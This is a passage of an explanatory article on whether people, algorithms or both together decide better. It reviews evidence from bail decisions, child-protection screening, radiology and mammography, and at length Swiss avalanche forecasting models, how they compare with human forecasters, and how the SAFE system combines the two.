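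It is less clear how far this applies to an avalanche forecaster or a judge, who may have information the program lacks. Someone who reads a hotel review on a screen has only the review, which the program also has. Only three of the experiments assigned person and AI separate parts of the task in advance. These showed a gain of 0.22, but the confidence interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be a loss or a much larger gain. Vaccaro and colleagues also point out that average accuracy may be the wrong measure where a few errors do extreme harm, as in bail decisions or radiology. People might be worth including if they prevent those errors, even if they make more small ones.

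Most of these experiments predate the spread of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). The same researchers have since repeated their review for generative AI only. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), they used AI agents to search for papers, decide which to include and extract the numbers. Their October 2026 run covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review.

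| | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of AI | mostly not generative | generative only |
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. The shortfall against the better party is no smaller than before, although it drops to 0.20 without eight outlying experiments. Both reviews probably overstate the shortfall slightly, because the better of two measured scores is more likely to have been helped by chance.

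The automated procedure is another source of doubt. A second AI model checked 30 papers at each stage and agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, but the researchers describe their checks as small. They also included only peer-reviewed papers, and peer review takes time, so most of the AI systems in these experiments must be much older than the ones the researchers used for their review.

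Only 54 of the 451 experiments in the 2026 review measured the AI alone, so the other 397 can show that generative AI helps people but not whether the AI would have done as well without them. The review also found better results on both measures when the person and the AI divided the work, for example by handling different sub-tasks, whereas the 2024 review had found no significant effect. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the new finding as exploratory because they examined many such factors without correcting for the number of comparisons, and because studies that divide the work may differ in other ways.

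### Courts, and the outcomes that nobody observes

Before a trial, an American judge may release a defendant on a promise to return or require cash bail first. The Public Safety Assessment, a scoring tool for these decisions, estimates the risks that the defendant will miss a court date, commit a new crime, or commit a new violent crime. In an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly determined whether the judge decided each case alone or with the assessment.

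*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai and colleagues, 2020) analysed preliminary data from the trial and found that the assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. There was some evidence that the assessment made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men it rated as risky.

Researchers need outcomes to tell whether such changes are improvements, but some of those outcomes can't be observed. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the mistake is on record, but if she detains someone who would have caused no trouble, nobody can observe that mistake. This missing-outcome problem, also called the selective labels problem, affects any attempt to compare judges with algorithms.

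Looking only at the defendants who went free can't solve the problem, because the judge chose them. Suppose she releases men with long criminal records only when a relative comes to court and offers to take them in, and most of these men then stay out of trouble. An algorithm trained on data that includes the records but not the relatives' offers would treat a long record as fairly harmless, and would recommend releasing men whom the judge had good reason to detain. Its forecasts would look accurate, because they could be checked only against the outcomes of the men with helpful relatives.

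Random assignment solves part of the problem. Suppose a judge decides 1,000 cases without a score and another 1,000, chosen by chance, with one:

| | Without score | With score |
|---|---|---|
| Released, no new crime | 560 | 570 |
| Released, new crime | 140 | 150 |
| Detained | 300 | 280 |

Let G be the number of defendants in each thousand who would commit no crime if released. G is unknown, but it should be about the same in both groups because the two groups were formed at random. The judge needlessly detained G − 560 of these people without the score and G − 570 with it, so the score prevented 10 needless detentions, whatever G is. It also led to 10 more releases that ended in a crime. If both errors count equally, the judge was exactly as accurate with the score as without it. The calculation assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision, which is reasonable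 if they never learn whether she saw it.

Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used random assignment in this way to reanalyse the Dane County trial. They count a decision as correct when it fits what the defendant would have done if released without cash bail. The algorithm's recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate by this standard, so the trial provides no evidence for even the modest claim that the algorithm helps.

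Ben-Michael and colleagues also examined how the algorithm would have done alone, although no case in the trial was decided that way. In this comparison the unknown quantity doesn't cancel out completely, because when the algorithm recommends release and the judge imposes cash bail, nobody sees what release would have led to. Researchers can still calculate limits by assuming first that all these defendants would have offended and then that none would. The team concluded that the algorithm alone would generally have been less accurate than the judge. In Dane County, then, the algorithm did not measurably improve the judge's decisions, and replacing the judge with it would not have improved them either.

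*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) reports results much less favourable to judges in another American jurisdiction, a city where judges saw an algorithm's bail recommendations and could override them. When they did so, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most chose their overrides no better than at random, much as Dawes and colleagues would have expected. The other 10% beat the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. They seem to have made more use of relevant private information and reacted less to striking events.

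Angelova and colleagues did not run a randomised trial, so they had to deal with the missing outcomes differently. Their method relies on cases reaching judges more or less by chance, and on some judges being more lenient than others. They use the outcomes of defendants released by lenient judges to estimate what would have happened if strict judges had released similar defendants. These estimates are weakest for defendants whom hardly any judge releases.

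The study compares judges who have the algorithm with the algorithm alone, and finds that most of the judges did not improve on it. It has no group of judges working without the algorithm, so it can't show whether the algorithm improved their decisions. If the aim is accuracy, the finding supports removing the right to override from most judges, or perhaps from all of them if a court can't identify the ones who do improve on the algorithm. A court that kept records of overrides might be able to identify them, but it would need many cases per judge and a way to deal with the missing outcomes.

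It isn't clear from either study why the two places differ. The algorithms, judges and measures of accuracy were different, and a finding about the judge in Dane County may not apply to anyone else. It would be a mistake to treat either result as true of courts in general.

Other research has looked at whether judges follow the advice, which is easier to measure than whether they should. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases with and without an explicit recommendation to the judge. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. She argues that recommendations work partly by changing the consequences of a decision for the judge, and not only by providing information about risk. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed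 recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual practice soon afterwards, and rates of pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so greater compliance with an algorithm doesn't necessarily mean better decisions. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on risk assessment in criminal justice and concluded that these tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Albright's larger figure is compatible with this conclusion because it covers only marginal cases.

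### Child protection

When somebody reports that a child may be in danger, a worker at the child-protection agency has to decide whether to send an investigator. Some agencies in the United States give these workers an algorithm's estimate of the risk, based on the family's records.

In one agency, faulty software miscalculated some of the inputs about families' earlier contact with child protection, so for a time workers saw scores that were sometimes wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this fault to test whether people can tell when an algorithm has made a mistake. Workers changed their behaviour after the agency introduced the tool, so they were not ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

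Dawes and colleagues had doubted that experts could be this selective. But these workers could look up the correct history in the agency's data system, an advantage experts often lack, so they could see facts that conflicted with a wrong score. It is harder to overrule a score that is based on correct data but is still wrong about the family's risk. The study compares workers who saw correct scores with workers who saw faulty ones, and it measures a score's error against what the software should have calculated, not against what happened to the child. It therefore can't establish complementarity, but it does show that people depart from the algorithm more often when it is wrong, which is one of the conditions for complementarity. It is also a good argument against full automation, since a system without the workers would have acted on every faulty score.

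Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a trial of 4,681 cases at a child-protection agency, randomising whether the workers who allocated investigations had access to an algorithm's risk score. When the score was available, fewer children went to hospital because of maltreatment, and admissions for child injuries fell by 29%. Disadvantaged groups benefited most, and Black children came under less surveillance than before.

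Grimon and Mills reported in an early version of their analysis that, surprisingly, workers with the tool investigated fewer of the families that the algorithm rated as high-risk, and more of the low-risk ones, than workers without it. They now think that the algorithm led workers to look harder at information that the score did not capture, and so to find children in danger at every level of predicted risk. If so, the tool helped in a way that a researcher would have missed by measuring only how often workers followed the score.

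*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* reports a second trial, which covered 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors received the standard case records either with or without a risk score. When they received the score, more of the children at highest predicted risk were given services or placed in foster care, and little changed for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and there was no evidence that racial disparities grew. The fall in reports is encouraging, but it is only indirect evidence that children were safer, because a child in foster care no longer lives with the family that somebody might have reported.

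Both trials compare people working alone with people using an algorithm, and both support the claim that the algorithm helps. They are stronger evidence for that claim than anything from the courts. Hospital admissions are also a better outcome measure than arrests in one respect, because a hospital admits an injured child whether or not anyone investigated the family.

Grimon and Mills also claim complementarity, but their experiment had no arm in which the algorithm decided alone, so they had to estimate what would have happened if it had. This estimate has a missing-outcome problem too, because an investigation may itself prevent an injury. If a worker investigated a family that the algorithm would have passed over, and the child was unharmed, we can't tell from the record whether the visit protected the child or was unnecessary. So the 29% reduction is based on random assignment, but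 the claim that workers and the algorithm together beat the algorithm alone is based on a model. To test that claim directly, an agency would have to let the algorithm decide alone in some randomly chosen cases, which, understandably, none of the agencies in these studies did.

### X-rays and mammograms

In medicine, researchers can avoid this difficulty by using old cases. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients, so their diagnoses didn't affect anyone's treatment. The radiologists gave the probability that each of several conditions was present. They had either the image alone or the image with an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history included the treating doctor's reasons for ordering the X-ray, vital signs and laboratory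 results. The AI had none of this, so the history was strictly private information, available only to the radiologists.

Each radiologist worked under all four conditions, in random order. In one version of the experiment, they read the same patients' cases under every condition, at least two weeks apart so that they would not remember their earlier answers. Because the researchers could also score the AI's predictions separately, they could test both whether the AI helped the radiologists and whether the combination did better than either alone.

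Even in old cases, missing outcomes made it hard to establish the correct diagnosis. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, and where one exists, doctors tend to order it only if a radiologist has recommended it. Agarwal and colleagues therefore measured accuracy by closeness to the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. This is probably the best available measure, but the panel could be wrong.

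The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates towards the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. The predictions improved their accuracy when the AI was confident and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. They also helped when the radiologists were unsure, but made them less accurate when they were confident. Seeing the clinical history did improve the radiologists' accuracy.

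The argument for support assumes that people have useful information the algorithm lacks and that they can combine it properly with the algorithm's. The radiologists had such information but could not combine the two properly. Someone who weighed all the evidence correctly could not do worse on average by receiving more of it, but the radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image.

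Agarwal and colleagues then calculated the best way to assign cases, given accuracy and the cost of radiologists' time. A program would use the AI's prediction to assign each case to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the AI's output. For most patients, the AI alone or the radiologist alone was best. The combination would be best much more often if radiologists used the AI's predictions correctly.

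Under this arrangement, the AI replaces the radiologist in some cases and she works without it in others. This uses the strengths of both, so the two still complement each other if the whole clinic counts as the team. But it counts against the usual idea of support, in which the expert sees the algorithm's estimate and makes up her own mind. The AI in the experiment dates from 2019 and was trained on about 250,000 X-rays, so the exact division of cases would probably be different with a current system, but a more accurate AI would not by itself correct the errors radiologists make in using it.

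The MASAI trial in Sweden tested a similar division of work on real patients. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in the Swedish screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to either this standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI-supported group, a program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read each mammogram that scored 10, and one radiologist read each of the others. The program also helped them detect suspicious areas.

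*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main results. The researchers counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years of the last one. Following the women for this long can recover missing outcomes, because a cancer that the radiologists overlooked may show up later. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The trial tested whether AI-supported reading was *non-inferior*, meaning not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance, and it was.

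Some reports claimed more, including AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The percentage is correct, but it reflects about 82 interval cancers among the 53,043 women in the AI arm and 93 among the 52,872 in the other, and chance alone would often produce a difference of 11. The trial is good evidence that AI-supported reading does no worse on this measure, but only weakly supports the claim that it does better.

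The evidence of improvement is stronger for sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening found, which was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. The share of healthy women correctly cleared was 98.5% in both arms. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) describes earlier analyses of the trial, which found 29% more cancers detected and 44% less reading work for radiologists.

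Going by these figures, screening found roughly 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, or about 80 more. If all the extra cancers would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, interval cancers should have fallen by about 80, but they fell by only 11. The next screening round might have caught some of the rest, and finding these early could be valuable. Some might never have caused harm. Both kinds count as successes when sensitivity is calculated, and only longer follow-up can show how many there are of each.

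MASAI compared radiologists alone with radiologists supported by AI, so it can show that the AI-supported system performs at least as well as people alone, with much less work. It can't test complementarity, because no woman had her mammogram read by the AI alone. It also had no arm with a single radiologist and no AI, so it can't separate the effect of the AI's help to the reader from the effect of sending the highest-risk images to two readers.

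Both sides of the argument about replacement can cite this trial. A radiologist read every mammogram with support from the AI, but there was no second radiologist for women with a score below 10, which produced the 44% reduction in work.

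## How do avalanche models compare with forecasters, and how are the two combined?

The Swiss avalanche service combines its forecasters' judgement with a model's more directly than the Swedish screening trial did. On winter afternoons, the forecasters and the model each estimate the next day's danger in the same format, and a program calculates a middle value before the forecasters discuss the result. Researchers have compared both sets of estimates with thousands of recorded avalanches.

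### From weather stations to a danger level

*Can model-based avalanche forecasts match the discriminatory skill of human danger-level forecasts?* (Techel, Purves and colleagues, 2025) describes a chain of models that begins with measurements from 147 automatic weather stations, most of them at elevations where avalanches start. SNOWPACK, a physics-based simulation of the snow cover, uses these measurements to calculate how the snow at each station has built up in layers, both on flat ground and on four virtual 38-degree slopes facing north, east, south and west. The service also runs SNOWPACK on a weather forecast instead of measurements to extend the simulation by up to 27 hours.

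The result is a great many numbers about layers at a great many points. Frank Techel, who forecasts avalanches at SLF and does research on the models, told Hartl (2025), in *World of Science*, that his colleagues rarely used SNOWPACK until about five years earlier. Three machine-learning models then made its output digestible:

| Model | What it estimates | What researchers trained it on |
|---|---|---|
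| Danger-level model | Probability of each danger level from 1 to 4 | Twenty years of weather data and snow simulations, with quality-checked danger levels |
| Instability model | Probability that the weakest simulated layer is unstable enough for a person to trigger an avalanche | Simulated snow layers, with the results of stability tests on real snow |
| Natural-avalanche model | Probability of at least one dry-snow avalanche of size 2 or larger, on a five-step scale, without a human trigger | Natural avalanches recorded near the stations |

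The danger-level model consists of 1,000 decision trees. Each tree sorts the day's conditions using a series of questions, such as how much snow has fallen in three days, and the model averages the trees' results. In an example from *Assessing the performance and explainability of an avalanche danger forecast model* (Pérez-Guillén, Techel and colleagues, 2025), level 3 gets 40% and level 4 gets 60%. The model then predicts level 4, but it also gives a weighted average of 3.6, which is close to 4−. The researchers merged level 5 with level 4 in the training data, so the model can't predict the highest level. Even level 4 was rare in those twenty years, and Cristina Pérez, who trained the model, told Bettzieche (2024) that this made level 4 hard to predict accurately.

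A person always sets the danger level because no instrument measures it, so the researchers had to choose whose judgement the model should learn from. They trained one version on the levels the service had published and another on a subset that people had checked afterwards. The version trained on published levels reproduced the forecasters' tendency to err on the cautious side, and the forecasters chose the version trained on the checked levels for live use.

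The formulas that Meehl studied predicted outcomes, whereas the danger-level model predicts roughly what a careful forecaster would say in hindsight. The model may well be more consistent than the forecasters, but if they repeat a mistake even in hindsight, a model trained on their judgements will reproduce it.

The other two models depend less on forecasters' opinions. The instability model uses six properties of a possible weak layer and the slab of snow above it to calculate a probability for every layer, and it reports the highest. The natural-avalanche model gives half its weight to the instability model's output and a quarter each to the new snow over one day and over three days.

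The model's training data depended on people noticing avalanches, which they often do late, especially when it is snowing. Techel and his colleagues later compared its predictions with radar detections from avalanche tracks where sensors can close a road automatically. The model reacted slightly late, and Techel thinks it learned the delay from the human observations.

All three models cover only dry-snow avalanches. They produce estimates for the stations, which the service then interpolates across the Alps, accounting for elevation and slope direction but not local terrain. An official deciding about a single gully above a road therefore gets a regional estimate, even if the map looks detailed.

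### How often the model and the forecasters agree

The danger-level model first ran live in the winter of 2020–21. One member of the warning team monitored its predictions, but nobody used them to prepare the forecast. Pérez-Guillén and colleagues compared the predictions with the published danger levels on 138 days, for the elevations and slope directions that the public forecast identified as most dangerous. The predictions matched the published levels about 70% of the time and differed by two levels in about 2% of cases.

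People also disagree about danger levels. In an analysis of nearly 10,000 local estimates by trained observers in Switzerland, observers less than about 10 km apart gave different levels 22% of the time, and the observers' estimates matched the regional forecast 76% of the time (Techel and Schweizer, 2017). By this standard, the model matched the published forecast only slightly less often than trained local observers did.

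Early coverage was more favourable. Swissinfo's *Avalanche forecasters train AI to help predict risks* reported that the model was 75% accurate and described this as equal to an experienced forecaster's reliability. But accuracy here means matching a danger level set by people, so it can't show whether the model is better or worse than those people.

When the model and the published forecast differed, the model usually gave a lower danger level. On north-facing slopes, it was one level lower in about 21% of cases and one level higher in about 11%. Some of this difference is expected because the researchers deliberately trained the model on less cautious levels than the published ones. The rest could mean that the forecasters were still too cautious or that the model missed some danger, and agreement rates can't distinguish between the two.

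The winter of 2020–21 is a better test than later winters in one respect, because from 2021–22 onwards every forecaster could see the model's predictions. Pérez-Guillén and colleagues left those later winters out because the model might have influenced the forecasts they were comparing it with.

### Checking both against avalanches

Techel and colleagues judged the models and the forecasters against actual avalanches instead of opinions. They collected 2,977 natural avalanches and 1,223 triggered by people from the three winters between 2022–23 and 2024–25. All were dry-snow slab avalanches of size 2 or larger, or smaller ones that caught someone. For each avalanche, the researchers looked up what the models had predicted by 3 p.m. the day before, when the forecasters meet, and what the service then published.

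A list of avalanches isn't enough for a comparison, because nobody reports the slopes that held. This is another form of the missing-outcome problem in the courts. The researchers dealt with it by choosing 709 reference points spread over the Swiss Alps, without assuming anything about whether avalanches happened there. With four slope directions and up to 395 days, this gave Techel and colleagues about 1.1 million combinations of place and day, which show how often each forecast occurs in general. They then calculated an event ratio for each forecast value:

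event ratio = number of avalanches with that forecast / number of reference cases with that forecast

Suppose the public forecast gives its highest rating to 2% of the reference cases, and 30% of all avalanches happen under that rating. Avalanches are then 15 times as common there as on average, which is an event ratio of 15. If 36% of the reference cases but only 0.9% of the avalanches are at level 1, the lowest rating, the event ratio there is 0.025. The ratio therefore rises by a factor of 600 from the lowest rating to the highest. The more steeply it rises, the better the forecast discriminates.

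Techel and colleagues first translated the forecasters' regional ratings into ratings for single points. A public forecast might give 3+ for north-facing slopes above 2,200 metres. For every other slope in the region, they subtracted one level, so that 3+ became 2+. Skiers also use this one-level rule when they plan tours. They then divided each model's probabilities into classes of the same size as the forecasters' sub-levels. If the forecasters rated 36% of the reference cases as level 1, the 36% with the lowest model probabilities formed the model's bottom class.

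The event ratio rose from each step to the next by these median factors:

| Avalanches | Forecasters | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 2.20 to 2.26 | 2.07 (natural-avalanche), 2.0 (danger-level), 1.63 (instability) |
| Human-triggered | 1.53 to 1.67 | 1.46 and 1.48 (danger-level and instability) |

The forecasters have a range of results because each model was missing on some days, and the researchers compared each model with the forecasters only on the days that model covered.

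The forecasters discriminated better than every model, but the gap was small except for the instability model on natural avalanches. The danger-level model came even closer to the forecasters over the whole scale. From the lowest class to the highest, the event ratio for natural avalanches rose by a factor of 1,163 for this model and by 1,206 to 1,274 for the forecasters. Over the nine steps, that is an average factor of about 2.19 per step for the model and 2.20 or 2.21 for the forecasters. This measure is less stable than the median because it depends heavily on the lowest class, where avalanches are rare.

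Techel and colleagues defined a model as good enough if, on its own, it forecasts avalanche danger about as skilfully as the experts. They conclude that the models are close to this standard, and that it may be time to move towards machine-made forecasts in a country with as many stations as Switzerland. This is a serious argument for replacement, because the forecasters had the models' output, field reports and years of experience, yet only slightly outperformed a program that had no field reports.

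### Why the forecasters' lead is hard to interpret

During these three winters the forecasters could see the models' predictions, so the published forecast was the joint work of people and models. The study therefore compares the average loss of the team, L(team), with that of the algorithm alone, L(algorithm). It does not measure L(person), the average loss of forecasters working without the models.

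The comparison therefore supports half of the claim that forecasters and models do better together than either does alone. Forecasters with models did slightly better than any of the three models without forecasters, but it is unknown whether they also did better than forecasters without models. Calculating event ratios for 2020–21, when the danger-level model ran live and the forecasters did not use it, would partly answer this question. It would show how the forecasters compared with this model without its help, although one winter contains few days of high danger.

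The forecasters' lead also doesn't show that they are better at turning information into an estimate, because they had information the models lacked about recent avalanches, tests in the snow and weak layers that observers had found. If the service fed reports of fresh avalanches into the models, the lead might shrink or disappear. Techel and colleagues want to add this kind of data. On Statler's criterion, once that data was added, the argument for keeping a person in the estimate would depend on information that still could not be fed into the models, such as a plough driver's phone call that nobody has recorded.

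The significance tests also look stronger than they are. Techel and colleagues report a statistically significant difference between forecasters and models in nearly all the comparisons. They drew 100 bootstrap samples from their data, picking cases at random and allowing repeats, and calculated the measures in each sample. They then tested whether the 100 results for the forecasters differed from the 100 results for a model.

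Suppose the forecasters' factor averages 2.20 over these samples and the model's 2.07, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the two vary independently, the model will score higher in about a third of comparisons between single samples, so the evidence for the forecasters is weak. But a test comparing 100 results with 100 would typically give a p-value far below 0.001, because averages of so many results are very stable. With ten samples of each, the same data would usually show no significant difference. Researchers choose how many artificial samples to draw, and drawing more adds no new avalanches to the data.

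A better test would calculate the forecasters' lead in each sample and report how often it was positive. It would also resample whole storms, since one storm can release dozens of avalanches that are hardly independent. For the natural-avalanche model, even the lenient test gave p = 0.08, which suggests that the model and the forecasters were about equally good at distinguishing days and places with natural avalanches from those without.

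The method also ignores calibration. Because the researchers matched the sizes of the classes, only the order of a model's predictions affected its score. A model that was half a level too low everywhere would have scored as well as a correct one, although a service could use its records to correct such a constant error.

Other features of the study favour either the forecasters or the models. The one-level rule changes the danger abruptly at the stated elevation, although the actual change is gradual, and this probably makes the forecasters look worse. The matched classes may have split the models' predictions in unfavourable places. The study also counted only whether avalanches occurred. The instability and natural-avalanche models were built for that narrower question, whereas a danger level also reflects how large avalanches may become.

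A warning can also prevent the human-triggered avalanches that would have confirmed it. When the service publishes level 4, many people stay off steep slopes and trigger fewer avalanches. The forecasters' event ratio did drop at the top of the scale. Skiers did not see the models' ratings, so this effect may have hurt the models' results less. If so, the forecasters' real lead on human-triggered avalanches is larger than the measured one.

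### How the Swiss service combines its drafts

In *SAFE*, Winkler, Trachsel and colleagues (2024) describe the Snow Avalanche Forecast Editor (SAFE), the program the service now uses to prepare its forecast. Its designers wanted to treat a model's output as another forecaster's opinion rather than another map to look at.

Each of the two or three forecasters on duty first drafts a forecast for the whole country independently. A module called the virtual forecaster produces another draft by converting the danger-level model's output into the forecasters' format. It interpolates the values between stations and finds the median for each elevation band in each of 149 small regions. It then turns the result into a level and sub-level, with the elevations and slope directions where that level applies. This conversion allows the model's output to be averaged with the forecasters' opinions, which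 aren't expressed as probabilities at weather stations.

SAFE then calculates a combined value from all the drafts and shows it beside them. The forecasters start their discussion from this value and can depart from it if they have reasons. They can also exclude a draft, for example because its author is still in training. They might exclude the model's draft when rain has reached as high as the stations and its predictions are obviously wrong. They then merge the small regions into about ten larger ones, roughly the most they can manage, and describe the danger in words. They assess wet-snow avalanches separately, without a model's draft.

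This procedure uses two methods that performed very differently in earlier research. It first combines the values by a fixed rule, like the equal weighting of manager and model that Blattberg and Hoch examined. Experts can then overrule the result in discussion, which is how the clinicians described by Dawes and colleagues lost accuracy. The service could test whether its discussions help by comparing both the combined values and the published forecasts with the avalanches that followed.

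SLF's *Does the wisdom of crowds lead to "better" avalanche forecasts?* explains the reasoning behind the independent drafts. According to jury theorems, a group of competent people who judge independently is more reliable than a single member. If three forecasters make independent errors and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time, but if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time. For the same reason, Techel says the model should be included in the group only if it is right more often than wrong.

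It is harder to make the drafts independent than to make them competent, because the forecasters write separately but can all see the models' predictions as they do so. If a forecaster lowers the danger level in her draft because the danger-level model predicts a low one, SAFE counts that prediction twice when it adds the virtual forecaster's draft. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues made a similar mistake when they treated the AI's reading of an X-ray as independent of their own. Hiding the danger-level model's output until the drafts are finished would be a simple but unpopular remedy.

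Winkler and colleagues also report that in the winter of 2023–24, when the virtual forecaster was still a test version outside SAFE, it was within one sub-level of the published forecast in 88% of cases. Two human forecasters are within one sub-level of each other in 95% of cases. Winkler and colleagues consider 88% a good result, and it probably is, but two features of the comparison make the model look better than it is.

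The forecasters could see the danger-level model's predictions that winter, and Bettzieche reports that the model had a place "at the table" when they discussed the danger, so some of the agreement may be due to its influence on them. The model was also compared with the published forecast, which pools several opinions and so has less random error than one forecaster's draft. If the model were as good as a typical forecaster and its errors were independent, it should agree with the published forecast more often than two individual forecasters agree with each other. By that reasoning, the benchmark for the model's agreement rate is somewhat above 95%.

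### Mean or median

Winkler and colleagues wrote in 2024 that SAFE takes the mean of the drafts. In February 2025, Techel told Hartl that the service takes the median. Techel's account is more recent, so the service probably now uses the median.

The choice matters more than it may seem to. SAFE turns sub-levels into numbers by subtracting 0.33 for a minus and adding 0.33 for a plus, so 3− is 2.67 and 3+ is 3.33. With two forecasters and the virtual forecaster, the two rules give these results:

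| Forecasters | Model | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3+ and 3+ | 2= | 2.89, nearest to 3= | 3+ |
| 3+ and 3+ | 1 | 2.56, nearest to 3− | 3+ |
| 3+ and 4− | 3+ | 3.44, nearest to 3+ | 3+ |
| 2= and 3= | 3= | 2.67, which is 3− | 3= |

If the values from two forecasters and the model are combined by taking the mean, the model always has a third of the weight. If the median is used instead, the model has no effect when the forecasters agree. When they disagree, the median is the model's value if it lies between theirs, and otherwise whichever forecaster's value is closer to the model's. The forecasters' values set the limits, and the model's value determines where the result falls within them. In the wildfire game studied by Straitouri and colleagues, by contrast, the program set the limits and the person chose within them.

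These limits are usually narrow because two forecasters differ by more than one sub-level in only about 5% of cases. The model's vote can therefore normally only decide between two neighbouring sub-levels. Any larger improvement the virtual forecaster makes to the published forecast would have to come through the discussion or its influence on the drafts.

Whether the mean or the median of the drafts is more accurate depends on the kind of errors the model makes. Suppose three drafts are equally good, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation of the error is then 0.58 for the mean and about 0.67 for the median, because the median ignores how far apart the drafts are. The mean is also safer with poor forecasters, in that its squared error can't be larger than the average squared error of the drafts, whereas the median's can. If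 two drafts are one level too high and the third is correct, the median is one level too high and the mean is two-thirds of a level too high.

The median is less sensitive to gross errors than the mean. In the table, a model prediction of level 1 would lower the mean from 3+ to 3−, and a forecaster in a hurry might not notice why. Excluding the model also guards against this, but only if somebody recognises the error. With a median, recognising it matters less, because excluding the model changes nothing when both forecasters agree.

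But when a model disagrees with both forecasters, the cause may be a mistake the forecasters share rather than a gross error by the model. "The good thing is that the models make different mistakes to us," Techel told Bettzieche. In the averaging formula, that difference is the reason to include a less accurate estimate.

Suppose each forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of 1.0, and the two forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.7 because they have similar training and read the same reports. The model's errors have a standard deviation of 1.2 but a correlation of only 0.4 with each forecaster's. Averaging the two forecasters' ratings gives an error standard deviation of 0.92. Adding the model with equal weight lowers this to 0.87, although the model is the least accurate of the three. Part of that gain comes from days when both forecasters are wrong in the same direction. If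 they give the same rating on such a day, the median of the three is that rating, whatever the model predicts.

These correlations are invented, but the service could estimate the real ones from the drafts it has, then use its own avalanche data to choose between the mean, the median and unequal weights. The correlation between the model and the forecasters may be higher than Techel's remark suggests, because the model learned from forecasters' judgements and both use data from the same stations.

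### What each side misses

Techel uses the model mainly to question his own forecast. He told Hartl that he prepares the forecast much as he did a few years ago. If the model's result differs from his, he asks whether he has overlooked something or whether the model lacks some information. He never looks at the instability model's output alone, but also checks whether the layers in the SNOWPACK simulation look plausible at a few stations.

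Forecasters sometimes have information that the danger-level model lacks. When a period of avalanches begins and reports of large ones come in, they raise or maintain the next day's danger level in response. The model has no record of these avalanches and calculates from the weather and the simulated snow. Techel thinks his own assessment is probably better than the model's in such cases. The extra information is about as easy to recognise as the broken leg in Meehl's example.

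Old snow with a persistent weak layer is a harder case. Such a layer stays buried in the snowpack and can release an avalanche long after the last snowfall. When the danger slowly declines from level 3 to level 2 in these conditions, the model often lowers its rating faster than the forecasters do. Techel says the forecasters don't know whether they are too cautious or the model fails to detect the weak layer, and that they have no settled way of taking the model into account.

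In their live test, Pérez-Guillén and colleagues also found that the model agreed less often with the published forecast in regions where persistent weak layers were common. Near Davos, forecasters named such layers as a problem on 69% of days. In February 2021, the model's danger level there fell from 3 to 1.5, while the published forecast fell gradually from 3+, reaching 1 only at the end of the month.

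An episode in March suggests that the model may have been wrong. From 23 to 26 March, the forecasters kept Davos at level 3 because of weak layers, while the model's value fell from 2.3 to 2.0. In the simulation, the critical cut length, a measure of how easily a crack spreads through a weak layer, remained short, which indicates an unstable snowpack. But new snow influenced the model's predictions most that month, and the amount of new snow was decreasing.

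This explains why the model's rating dropped, but doesn't prove that the drop was wrong. Testing that would require counting avalanches on only the days when the model's rating had dropped and the forecasters' had not. Human Correction, the condition that Campagner and colleagues use for yes-or-no judgements, likewise depends on which is right when human and model disagree. Techel and colleagues pooled all days in their comparison, so their results don't show whether the drop was wrong. In practice, the starting point is the median, so if both forecasters stay at 3=, it is 3= however low the model's rating goes.

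Forecasters also have weaknesses. Techel admits that people aren't always consistent, and that someone with a strong personality might push a proposal through if the group had no numerical starting point. Forecasters also have more data than they can read, so they have to select. Two or three people can't assess and write a text for each of the 149 small regions, so they group the regions and lose the differences within each group. A model can calculate values for every region every three hours. In storms, the danger-level model often raised its danger rating several hours before the published forecast, which comes out only at fixed times.

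However, the model's advantage in storms depends on the weather forecast. In mid-March 2021, the weather model predicted too little snow for the Davos region, and the danger-level predictions that relied on its forecast were also too low. The version that used measured snowfall came closer to level 4, but only after the snow had fallen. A forecaster with good reason to distrust the weather forecast can allow for such an error in advance.

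### Learning from avalanches in other countries

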